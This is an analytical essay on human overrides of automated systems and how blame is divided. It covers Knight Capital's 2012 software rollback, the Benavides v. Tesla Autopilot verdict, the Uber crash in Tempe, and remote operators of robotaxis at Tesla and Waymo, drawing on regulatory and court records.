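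In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. The department dropped the prosecution in 2025 in return for a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including more money for the families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but concluded that he had no power to refuse it. Families of the victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

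## Knight Capital, 2012: a software rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, developed and ran its own trading software and employed the people who tried to repair it. In the 737 MAX cases, by contrast, investigators had to divide responsibility among a manufacturer, two airlines and their crews. On 1 August 2012, one of Knight's eight servers began sending the stock market far more orders than customers had asked for. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed new software from the other seven servers, which were working correctly, and those servers began to fail in the same way. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading.

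The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated Knight and settled with the firm in October 2013. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), contains the most detailed official account.

### The router and the reused flag

An order router is a program that carries out customers' orders. If a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, the router looks for shares on offer and might send an order for 300 to one exchange and an order for 700 to another. Traders call the customer's order the parent order and the smaller ones child orders. The router has to count the shares bought so that it stops sending child orders once the total reaches 1,000.

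Knight's router still contained a feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled, but nobody noticed because nobody was using it.

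In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. The router read a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on each of these orders, to decide how to handle it. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if they also removed Power Peg from every server, which they intended to do when they installed the new code.

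Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so it would treat a flagged order differently from the other seven. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

| | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New code (seven servers) | Normal routing | Correct handling under the new programme |
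| Old code (eighth server) | Normal routing | Power Peg starts and does not stop |

### From the first email to the rollback

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The wording may also have obscured the problem, since a reader could take it to mean that an obsolete feature was safely switched off.

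When the market opened, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

Senior staff saw almost at once that something was wrong. Trades were piling up in a holding account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the buildup came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alarms, and its figures became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

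Knight had no procedures for handling an incident like this. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. According to the SEC, this "worsened the problem", because those servers still had Power Peg and further flagged orders activated it there too.

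By the time the router stopped sending orders, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

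Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Its shares fell 32 per cent that day and 63 per cent the next. A group of investors saved the firm with $400 million, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012), and it merged with another trading firm the following July.

### How much of the loss came from the rollback

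No one can tell from the public record how much of the loss came before the rollback and how much came after, because the SEC does not give the time of the rollback or the number of trades each server made.

The number of orders the rollback added could depend heavily on its timing, which is missing from the record. Suppose that every faulty server sent orders at the same steady rate. If staff removed the new code after 20 minutes, about 91 per cent of the orders went out afterwards. The eighth server would have sent some of those anyway, so the rollback added about 80 per cent of the total. If staff removed the code after 40 minutes, the figures are 50 and 44 per cent. The real servers probably did not behave so evenly, since each one failed only when flagged orders reached it.

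Two statements in the SEC's account are also hard to reconcile. The SEC describes the 212 orders as having reached Knight before the market opened, but it also says that the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. Perhaps some servers received orders that Knight already held, but the SEC does not explain this.

Even a complete log of the orders would not be enough to divide the losses neatly. The New York Times reported that Knight's buying had pushed prices up, and that the firm appeared to have lost money when it sold the shares back at lower prices. The loss on a share bought in the first minute therefore depended partly on what the servers did in the fortieth. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that the prices of stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4 per cent during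 the glitch and took a day to return.

Missing one server was a small slip, but it was not clearly a minor fault in the sense that the stuck valve at Three Mile Island was, because the eighth server would have gone on trading if staff had done nothing, and Knight had no prescribed remedy. Knight could still have reached a safe state by disconnecting the router. That would have stopped new trades, but the firm would still have owned the positions it had already built up, and some customers' orders would have gone unfilled.

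### Why going back to the old version failed

Going back to the previous version is normally a sound response when software fails soon after a change. The change is the most likely cause, the old version has worked before, and engineers can restore it quickly, before they understand the fault. The engineer John Allspaw made this point in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), asking whether anyone should be surprised that a team with newly installed code tried going back to the last working version.

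Knight's old code had run safely only on days when no order carried the flag. On 1 August orders did carry it, and they still did after the staff uninstalled the new code. The staff apparently thought the new code was at fault, but the flag was the trigger, and the new code had protected seven servers from it. They removed the part that worked, much as the captain of TransAsia 235 shut down his only working engine.

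Staff could have stopped or limited the damage in several other ways. Taking the eighth server out of service or giving it the new code required knowing that it was different, and stopping flagged orders from reaching the router required knowing what the flag did. Staff could have disconnected the whole router without diagnosing the fault.

Comparing the servers would probably have shown that only one was misbehaving, but the staff may not have been able to do this under pressure. The SEC found that Knight did not adequately monitor the router's output and had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering it. The 97 emails named Power Peg, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem after trading began.

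### The charges against the firm

The SEC charged only the firm, mainly under the market access rule it had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers and dealers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent mistaken orders and to stop trading that would exceed their capital limits. This was the first case under the rule, according to the SEC's press release (2013).

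The SEC found that the router had no adequate check on outgoing orders and that Knight had not connected its capital limits to anything that could block an order. It also faulted the firm's procedures for installing code and handling incidents. It concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

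Knight had a warning the previous October, when staff kept using test data after a disaster exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC called the violations "willful", which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

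The order names no employees and attributes the rollback to "Knight". The press release omits the rollback and identifies two "technology missteps", the code change in 2005 and the faulty installation in 2012. Elish would expect a moral crumple zone here, because an automated system had failed in public and a few people had visibly made the failure worse, but the regulator did not single those people out for blame.

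Allspaw objected that the SEC's order was a compliance finding and should not be read as an accident investigation. The SEC could list what Knight had failed to do without explaining why its staff acted as they did, and electronic trading had no independent investigator comparable to the NTSB. He also thought words like "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" let a regulator judge controls by their results. A commenter, JC, replied that the SEC had required risk controls at the connection to the market years before the accident.

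JC's reply is persuasive for the capital limits. The rule required controls that could prevent orders, but Knight's main monitoring tool only displayed trades after they had happened, and that gap could be seen without an accident. Allspaw's objection applies better to the emails, because it is much easier to suggest, as the SEC did, that Knight should have built them into its monitoring once you know which of a firm's many automatic messages mattered.

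### What a case against the staff would have needed

The SEC's silence about individual blame does not clear the people who rolled back the code. The market access rule places its duties on the broker, so a case against an engineer would have needed another legal basis, such as a duty that applied to the engineer personally, and facts that the order does not contain.

The most important question is what the staff knew when they acted. They would look careless if they knew that only the eighth server was failing, or that the old code would react to the flag. But if they saw only a flood of unexplained trades on the first day of a new program, the rollback was a reasonable guess. Allspaw listed similar questions for an inquiry, including what made the team consider a rollback and whether they discussed it or one person acted alone.

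A case would also have to show that a competent engineer would have chosen something safer and had the authority to do it. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted business for a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, and nobody had told the technology staff when they could do it, even if the choice looks obvious now. People can also face criticism for stopping a system too readily. Allspaw (2019) recalls that when a technical fault led the New York Stock Exchange to halt trading for several hours in July 2015, The New York Times published an opinion article that treated the halt as unnecessary.

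Holding the staff responsible for a share of the loss would require establishing how much the rollback added to it, and the public record is not enough to establish that. On the known facts, the rollback was an error in Shappell and Wiegmann's sense, since there is no evidence that it broke a rule.

The senior staff who watched the holding account are harder to excuse. They did not need to identify the faulty code to see that the firm was acquiring huge unintended positions. They could argue that the monitoring tool was unreliable and that the firm had never decided who should stop the router.

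Later accounts differ about why the technician missed the eighth server. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the error to an installation script that failed silently when connections dropped. The SEC mentions no such script and says only that the technician did not copy the code. If the script did fail silently, the technician may have had good reason to think all eight servers were ready.

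### A risk model that leaves out the rollback

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) use Knight to illustrate a formula meant partly for AI agents that act on live systems. They calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the expected size of the harm. They estimate that stronger human oversight, including a way to halt trading within five minutes, would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million.

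That figure depends on an assumed maximum loss of $500 million and an assumed value of 0.9 for both Knight's level of automation and the probability of harm. The paper works backwards from the actual loss to a 98 per cent chance of failure, but a single accident cannot establish such a probability.

For this type of incident, the larger problem is that people in the model can only limit the harm. Srivastava and Sah write that the losses grew until "human operators halted" the system, but they do not mention that Knight's staff had first spread the fault to seven more servers. To include this, a model would have to make the size of the harm depend on what people do after the failure.

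They also list rollback procedures among the measures that would have made a failure less likely, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends automated rollback in its summary of the case. But a system that automatically restored the previous version would have put Power Peg back on the seven servers, as the staff did, and probably sooner. To help Knight, it would have had to check first that the old code could handle the new orders.

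## Benavides v. Tesla: a driver's foot on the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S after dark on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while his foot stayed on the accelerator. Unlike Knight's staff, who knew that something had gone wrong before they touched the software, he noticed nothing wrong until he looked up and saw a truck in front of him. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

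Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first case over an Autopilot crash that killed a third party.

### What the accelerator switched off

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts that both sides mostly accepted in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot combined a cruise control that adjusted the car's speed to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. On a road like this one, the cruise control would not go above 45 mph, but a driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator. While he pressed it, Autosteer kept steering, but the cruise control would not brake. The cruise control took over again when he released the pedal.

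After the driver had pressed the accelerator for six seconds, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee's message appeared about 66 seconds before the crash, and at 62 mph a car covers more than a mile in that time. Autopilot shut itself off and displayed another visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. That count is consistent with the order only if most of the warnings came before the braking message.

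The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking as well.

### How far this counts as an override

McGee's foot replaced Autopilot's control of the car's speed, so it was an override as defined here. But he was not responding to a fault, because he had not noticed one. He almost certainly pressed the pedal on purpose, to go faster, and he did so before he dropped the phone. He probably did not mean to turn off the automatic braking. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked car when Autopilot was on, and he may have missed the dashboard message or forgotten it a minute later. The same definition would count every press of the accelerator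 by a motorist using cruise control as an override. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to faults, but it does show how a person can switch off part of a system without realising it.

It is also unclear how much harm the override added. Tesla says the car would never have stopped at a stop sign by itself, and that emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. If that is right, the car might well have driven through the junction at 45 mph even if McGee had not touched the pedal, and the override would mainly have added speed. A car at 62 mph has about 90 per cent more kinetic energy than at 45, and it covers 1,000 feet, the distance from which McGee could have seen the junction, in 11 seconds rather than 15.

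This complicates one of Tesla's arguments. The company told the court that no car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'". But if the car would not have braked for the Tahoe anyway, the driver's foot on the accelerator does little to explain why it did not brake. Tesla's other argument, that no manufacturer offered such braking in 2019, does not depend on whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

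### Tesla's case against the driver

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and his own statements support much of that argument. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He drove the road every week and knew that the stop sign was there and that he was responsible for stopping. He also admitted that he had never read the owner's manual. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, agreed that McGee could have crashed in the same way without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

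Tesla also compared the Model S with its competitors. More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted the roads on which drivers could use it. Only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla tested the top-rated 2019 cars, and none avoided a collision under the conditions of McGee's crash.

These comparisons are good evidence of what a buyer could expect in 2019, but weaker evidence that the design was reasonably safe, since a whole industry can omit the same safeguard. The Cadillac shows that a carmaker could restrict its system to certain roads, although Tesla answers that Cadillac's system was hands-free and built around maps, unlike Autopilot.

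### The plaintiffs' case against Tesla

According to the manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. The software still let McGee turn it on while driving on Card Sound Road, which has two lanes, several curves and almost no lighting. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply to the NTSB, and it maintains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, rejected the recommendation. Without Autosteer, McGee would have had to steer, which might have made him less willing to look at the floor, though the plaintiffs could not prove that it would have stopped him.

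The plaintiffs' case on driver monitoring was stronger. Autopilot measured attention by detecting hands on the wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the system could not detect that he was looking down. Tesla cites those 20 seconds as evidence that he was in control, but they also show that hand detection was the wrong way to measure attention.

The car had also recorded that Autopilot locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, with many of the lockouts less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip he had already been locked out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, thought that the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended him from using Autopilot that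 day. A longer lockout would have kept Autopilot off whether or not McGee obeyed another message.

The evidence on marketing was more mixed. A Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and two days before the crash Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, suggested that monitoring the driver would soon be of little use. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk, and he said that Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase. But one of Florida's tests for a defective design is based on what an ordinary consumer would expect, so advertising can be relevant whether or not this driver saw it. NHTSA later called the name "Autopilot" misleading. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself, though even that share is worrying if those drivers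 own the car.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding crash data. Tesla said it had produced evidence late by mistake (Fortune, 2025). By Tesla's account, Judge Bloom found no bad faith before the trial and later ruled that the issue could not support punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed a guilty conscience. Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not have caused it, but could make jurors less willing to believe the company about everything else, which is why Tesla cites the issue as a ground for a new trial.

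### The verdict in numbers

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported. The jury assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee and valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It valued Angulo's loss at $70 million, $16 million more than the plaintiffs had requested for him.

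| | Benavides's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.0m | $70.0m | $129.0m |
| McGee's 67 per cent | $39.5m | $46.9m | $86.4m |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

McGee was not a party to the trial, and the judgment did not require Tesla to pay his share of the compensatory damages. The percentages of fault did not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, because those are meant to punish rather than to compensate for a loss. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

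### Bloom's ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. She refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she concluded that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

The case is now before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla again blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla and warns that manufacturers will abandon safety features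 if adding one exposes them to liability for omitting others (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support the company (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). No decision had been reported by autumn 2026.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages. In an earlier case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court would not let the plaintiff claim punitive damages over a 2018 Tesla, because Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Federal judges must apply Florida law in *Benavides*. Bloom considered *Banner* different because it seemed to lack evidence of what Tesla knew about the dangers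 and could have done about them. Tesla replies that the evidence in the two cases was materially the same.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) relies instead on the jury's finding that McGee was primarily responsible. That argument is weaker because a company can bear the smaller share of fault for a crash and still have been grossly negligent.

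If the court allows punitive damages, the amount may depend on whether Florida's cap is based on all the compensatory damages or only Tesla's share. The cap is three times compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the punitive award intact. Tesla says the cap applies only to its share, which would reduce the award to about $128 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits the award to the amount of that share, about $43 million.

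### What 33 per cent means

The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility for the loss among the people and companies it had to compare. The plaintiffs first had to show that a defect or an inadequate warning had probably contributed to the crash, and only then did the jury divide the fault. Tesla's 33 per cent therefore does not mean that a better design would have had a one-in-three chance of preventing the crash, because a jury that believed only that should have found for Tesla.

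The jury set the percentages by judging how to weigh McGee's inattention against a defect in the car. The percentages do not measure physical causation, because the counterfactual test cannot rank the two, and no measurement could show that the right figure was 33 percent rather than 25 or 40. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation.

Engineers can learn little from the number. Tesla complains that nobody can tell which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted, so the verdict does not establish whether the company should have restricted the roads, monitored the driver's eyes, improved the braking or written better warnings. The number also does not apply to other crashes. Marquette Law School reports that in an earlier Autopilot trial, over a driver who had been drinking, the jury put no blame on Tesla.

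### Tempe, 2018: an operator who did not intervene

McGee unintentionally overrode some of the car's automation, whereas the operator in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, failed to take over when she should have. The test car was driving itself at night when Elaine Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's final report of 2019, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had programmed it to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

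The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. That outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Vasquez, unlike some of the people Elish describes,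 could have prevented the death by watching the road.

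## Robotaxis and their remote staff, 2025 and 2026

Vasquez sat in the car she had to watch, but robotaxi companies now run many cars with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff, often in another state, help cars that get stuck or cannot interpret what is ahead. By October 2026, remote operators at Tesla had driven five cars into stationary objects, and a remote agent at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had wrongly told a car that a school bus was not showing its stop signals.

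On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies fourteen questions about their remote staff. The companies' replies and the report his office published in March describe what these employees may do and show how much the companies prefer not to disclose.

### What remote staff may do

Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff can make suggestions to Aurora's driverless trucks but cannot steer or brake them. A truck that gets no reply should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

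Tesla allows both. In its letter of 26 March, Tesla calls remote driving a last resort, for when the operator has tried everything else. It is meant to let Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its agents do not watch the cars. When a car sends a question, an agent from a general pool answers it, usually within seconds, and then takes the next question from another car. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day as its letter to Markey, reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

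| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | Advice, a new path or destination, short low-speed nudges, system reboots | Answers to the car's questions, suggested paths |
| Remote driving | Takeover at 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph | None, except a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, unused outside training |
| Staff | Austin and Palo Alto | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
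| How often staff step in | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Markey had also asked for every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote staff were involved. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter, although remote operators had by then crashed two of its cars. Waymo called the information confidential, five weeks after its agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus.

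### Tesla's five crashes

American companies must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. Tesla at first withheld the crash description in each report as confidential business information. It released the descriptions in May 2026, when the first two crashes below became public. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the first three crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises a later Electrek article on the two in August.

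| Crash | The car before the takeover | What it hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Would not go forward, so a safety monitor on board asked for help | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | A safety monitor had asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | Stopped on a dead-end residential road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
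| Dallas, August 2026 | Stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| Austin, August 2026 | In an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

A later count in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, still found five reports in late November. The newsletter says that in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, and that the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. The fifth is probably the report on the alley crash, since the January report at least mentions navigation.

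In most of these cases, the fault was that a car stood still. This is minor by the definition used here, because sending somebody to collect the car would have caused little more than a delay. A stationary car can block a narrow street, so Tesla has good reason to want it moved, but waiting would have avoided the damage to the fence, the SUV and the dumpster.

### Five crashes out of how many takeovers

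Tesla's crash reports cannot show how often remote takeovers go wrong, because a takeover that ends without a collision produces no crash report. Electrek wrote in July that "every remote intervention that has appeared in a crash report ended in a collision," which is true but would be true however good Tesla's remote operators were. Five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten went wrong if operators had taken control 50 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Electrek also says that nobody can calculate a rate while Tesla keeps the number of takeovers secret.

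Comparing crashes by distance driven is slightly more informative. Remote operators were driving in 5 of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counts, or about 12 per cent. They are very unlikely to have driven 12 per cent of the miles if Tesla does treat remote driving as a last resort and cap it at 10 mph. If they drove 1 per cent, for example, the crash rate per mile would be about 13 times as high under remote driving as in the rest of the fleet's driving.

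Even that would not show that the operators drive worse than the software. They take over only where the software can't handle the situation, which may be a tight alley or a street half blocked by a mixer, and the software might have hit the dumpster too. The collisions were also slow, and this comparison counts a scrape at walking pace the same as a crash that puts somebody in hospital.

### How the forms recorded the driver

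The crash form has a field for the type of driver or operator. Tesla first entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" there for the Houston crash, and did so again for both August crashes. In all its reports before Houston, it left the field blank or listed somebody inside the car. Tesla has therefore coded three of the five crashes correctly, and a search of that field for remote drivers would miss the two fastest crashes.

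According to Motorhead, Tesla also reported its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. An analyst who relied on this entry would attribute the crashes to the software, although a person was driving. That would be the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the form could obscure the person's role.

Somebody filling in the form might reasonably call Tesla's software engaged even when an operator has taken over, because the software has to grant the operator access and then enforces the speed limit. Two separate entries would remove the doubt: whether the software was running, and who was steering at the moment of impact. Without them, the same crash can count for or against automation depending on which column an analyst reads.

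The coding also affects comparisons between companies. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have filed since 2021, which fits what both companies told Markey. These reports are weak evidence that advising a car remotely is safer than driving it remotely, because the driver field would not show an agent who gave a car bad advice before a crash.

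### Vehicle, operator, interface and company

The evidence against an operator is strongest for the first crash. The car would not move forward, which may have been the correct response. The operator accelerated, turned left, went over the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Kerbs and fences are normally easy to see, but operators see the road through cameras and a wireless link, and Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 8 mph a car travels about three and a half feet in that time. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its own delay.

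Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both early Austin crashes. If so, Tesla handed control to a remote operator while a person with a direct view of the fence sat within reach of the brake. Motorhead says only that Tesla's monitors rode in the front seat, which could mean the passenger's side. In that case, the monitor could see the fence but perhaps do little to stop the car.

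The January crash looks similar, though the public accounts of it are less detailed. They include a request for help with navigation but no sign that the car was failing. The operator then drove it into a barricade at 9 mph. That speed was within Tesla's limit, so the limit would not have prevented either crash. At Waymo's 2 mph, the car would have had about a twentieth of the kinetic energy.

The Houston crash is different because the operator may have had no chance to see the stump, which Tesla describes as "hidden". Tesla says the car "entered a grassy slope" while the software was receiving remote support, and that the operator hit the stump while continuing to recover the car. It is unclear from this whether the operator or the software steered the car off the road. The most questionable decision was to keep driving over ground the operator could not inspect, when a field worker could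 have walked across it. It is not known whether the operator chose to do this or was following a Tesla instruction.

In Dallas the car was moving at about 7 inches a second, so slow reactions and a delayed picture explain little. The operator most likely misjudged the gap. The operator in Austin probably did too, in an alley where the car had to pass between a pole and a dumpster. Judging a few inches of clearance from camera images is hard, and an interface that displayed the measured distance on each side would help more than telling operators to be careful.

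Tesla has not said publicly whether automatic braking stayed on when remote operators took control in the five crashes. Its letter lists the checks that apply during remote driving, including limits on speed and acceleration, the quality of the connection and the health of the car, but the list does not mention braking for obstacles. If automatic braking stayed on, it failed to prevent five collisions with stationary objects. If taking control switched it off, the operators lacked a protection they needed, as McGee did when his foot on the accelerator disabled his car's cruise-control braking.

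Tesla built the cars, chose the speed limit, designed the operators' controls and employs the operators, so it cannot blame a separate manufacturer or operating company, as the companies in the aviation cases could. The operators' steering was the last cause of each collision, and in the first two it looks like ordinary bad driving. In the other three, the operators' limited view through the cameras explains more than bad driving does, and only Tesla can improve that view.

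### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's case began when one of its cars correctly stopped, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for these signals on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

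Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anybody.

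The agent's "No" was an override in the sense used here. The car was in a safe state when it sent the question, and it could have kept waiting until the bus retracted its stop arms and left, which would have held up one lane. The answer added risk but caused no actual harm. A correct answer would have removed only part of the risk, because four vehicles had already passed the bus. It might have prevented two of the six passes if the vehicle behind the Waymo had also stayed put.

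### Why an agent might say no

The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. According to its account, four other drivers had passed the bus as though its signals were off before the agent replied, which could have misled someone looking at camera images. The wording of the question may also have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so it is unclear which part the agent's "No" was meant to deny.

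Waymo's letter describes conditions in which a quick glance would be natural. Agents answer each question without having followed the journey, much like Bainbridge's operator called to the controls by an alarm. Waymo measures them on correctness and handling time. It also says that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, so an agent who takes too long may often find that the car no longer needs an answer. This doesn't show that the agent in Novi was hurrying, but it suggests that an inquiry should start by asking which images were on the agent's screen and for how long.

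The company suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training before the agent can return. Retraining someone who has misread a school bus is sensible, but retraining alone would be the "blame and train" response that Reason distrusted, because the next agent would face the same two-part question under the same time pressure.

### A car that may refuse advice

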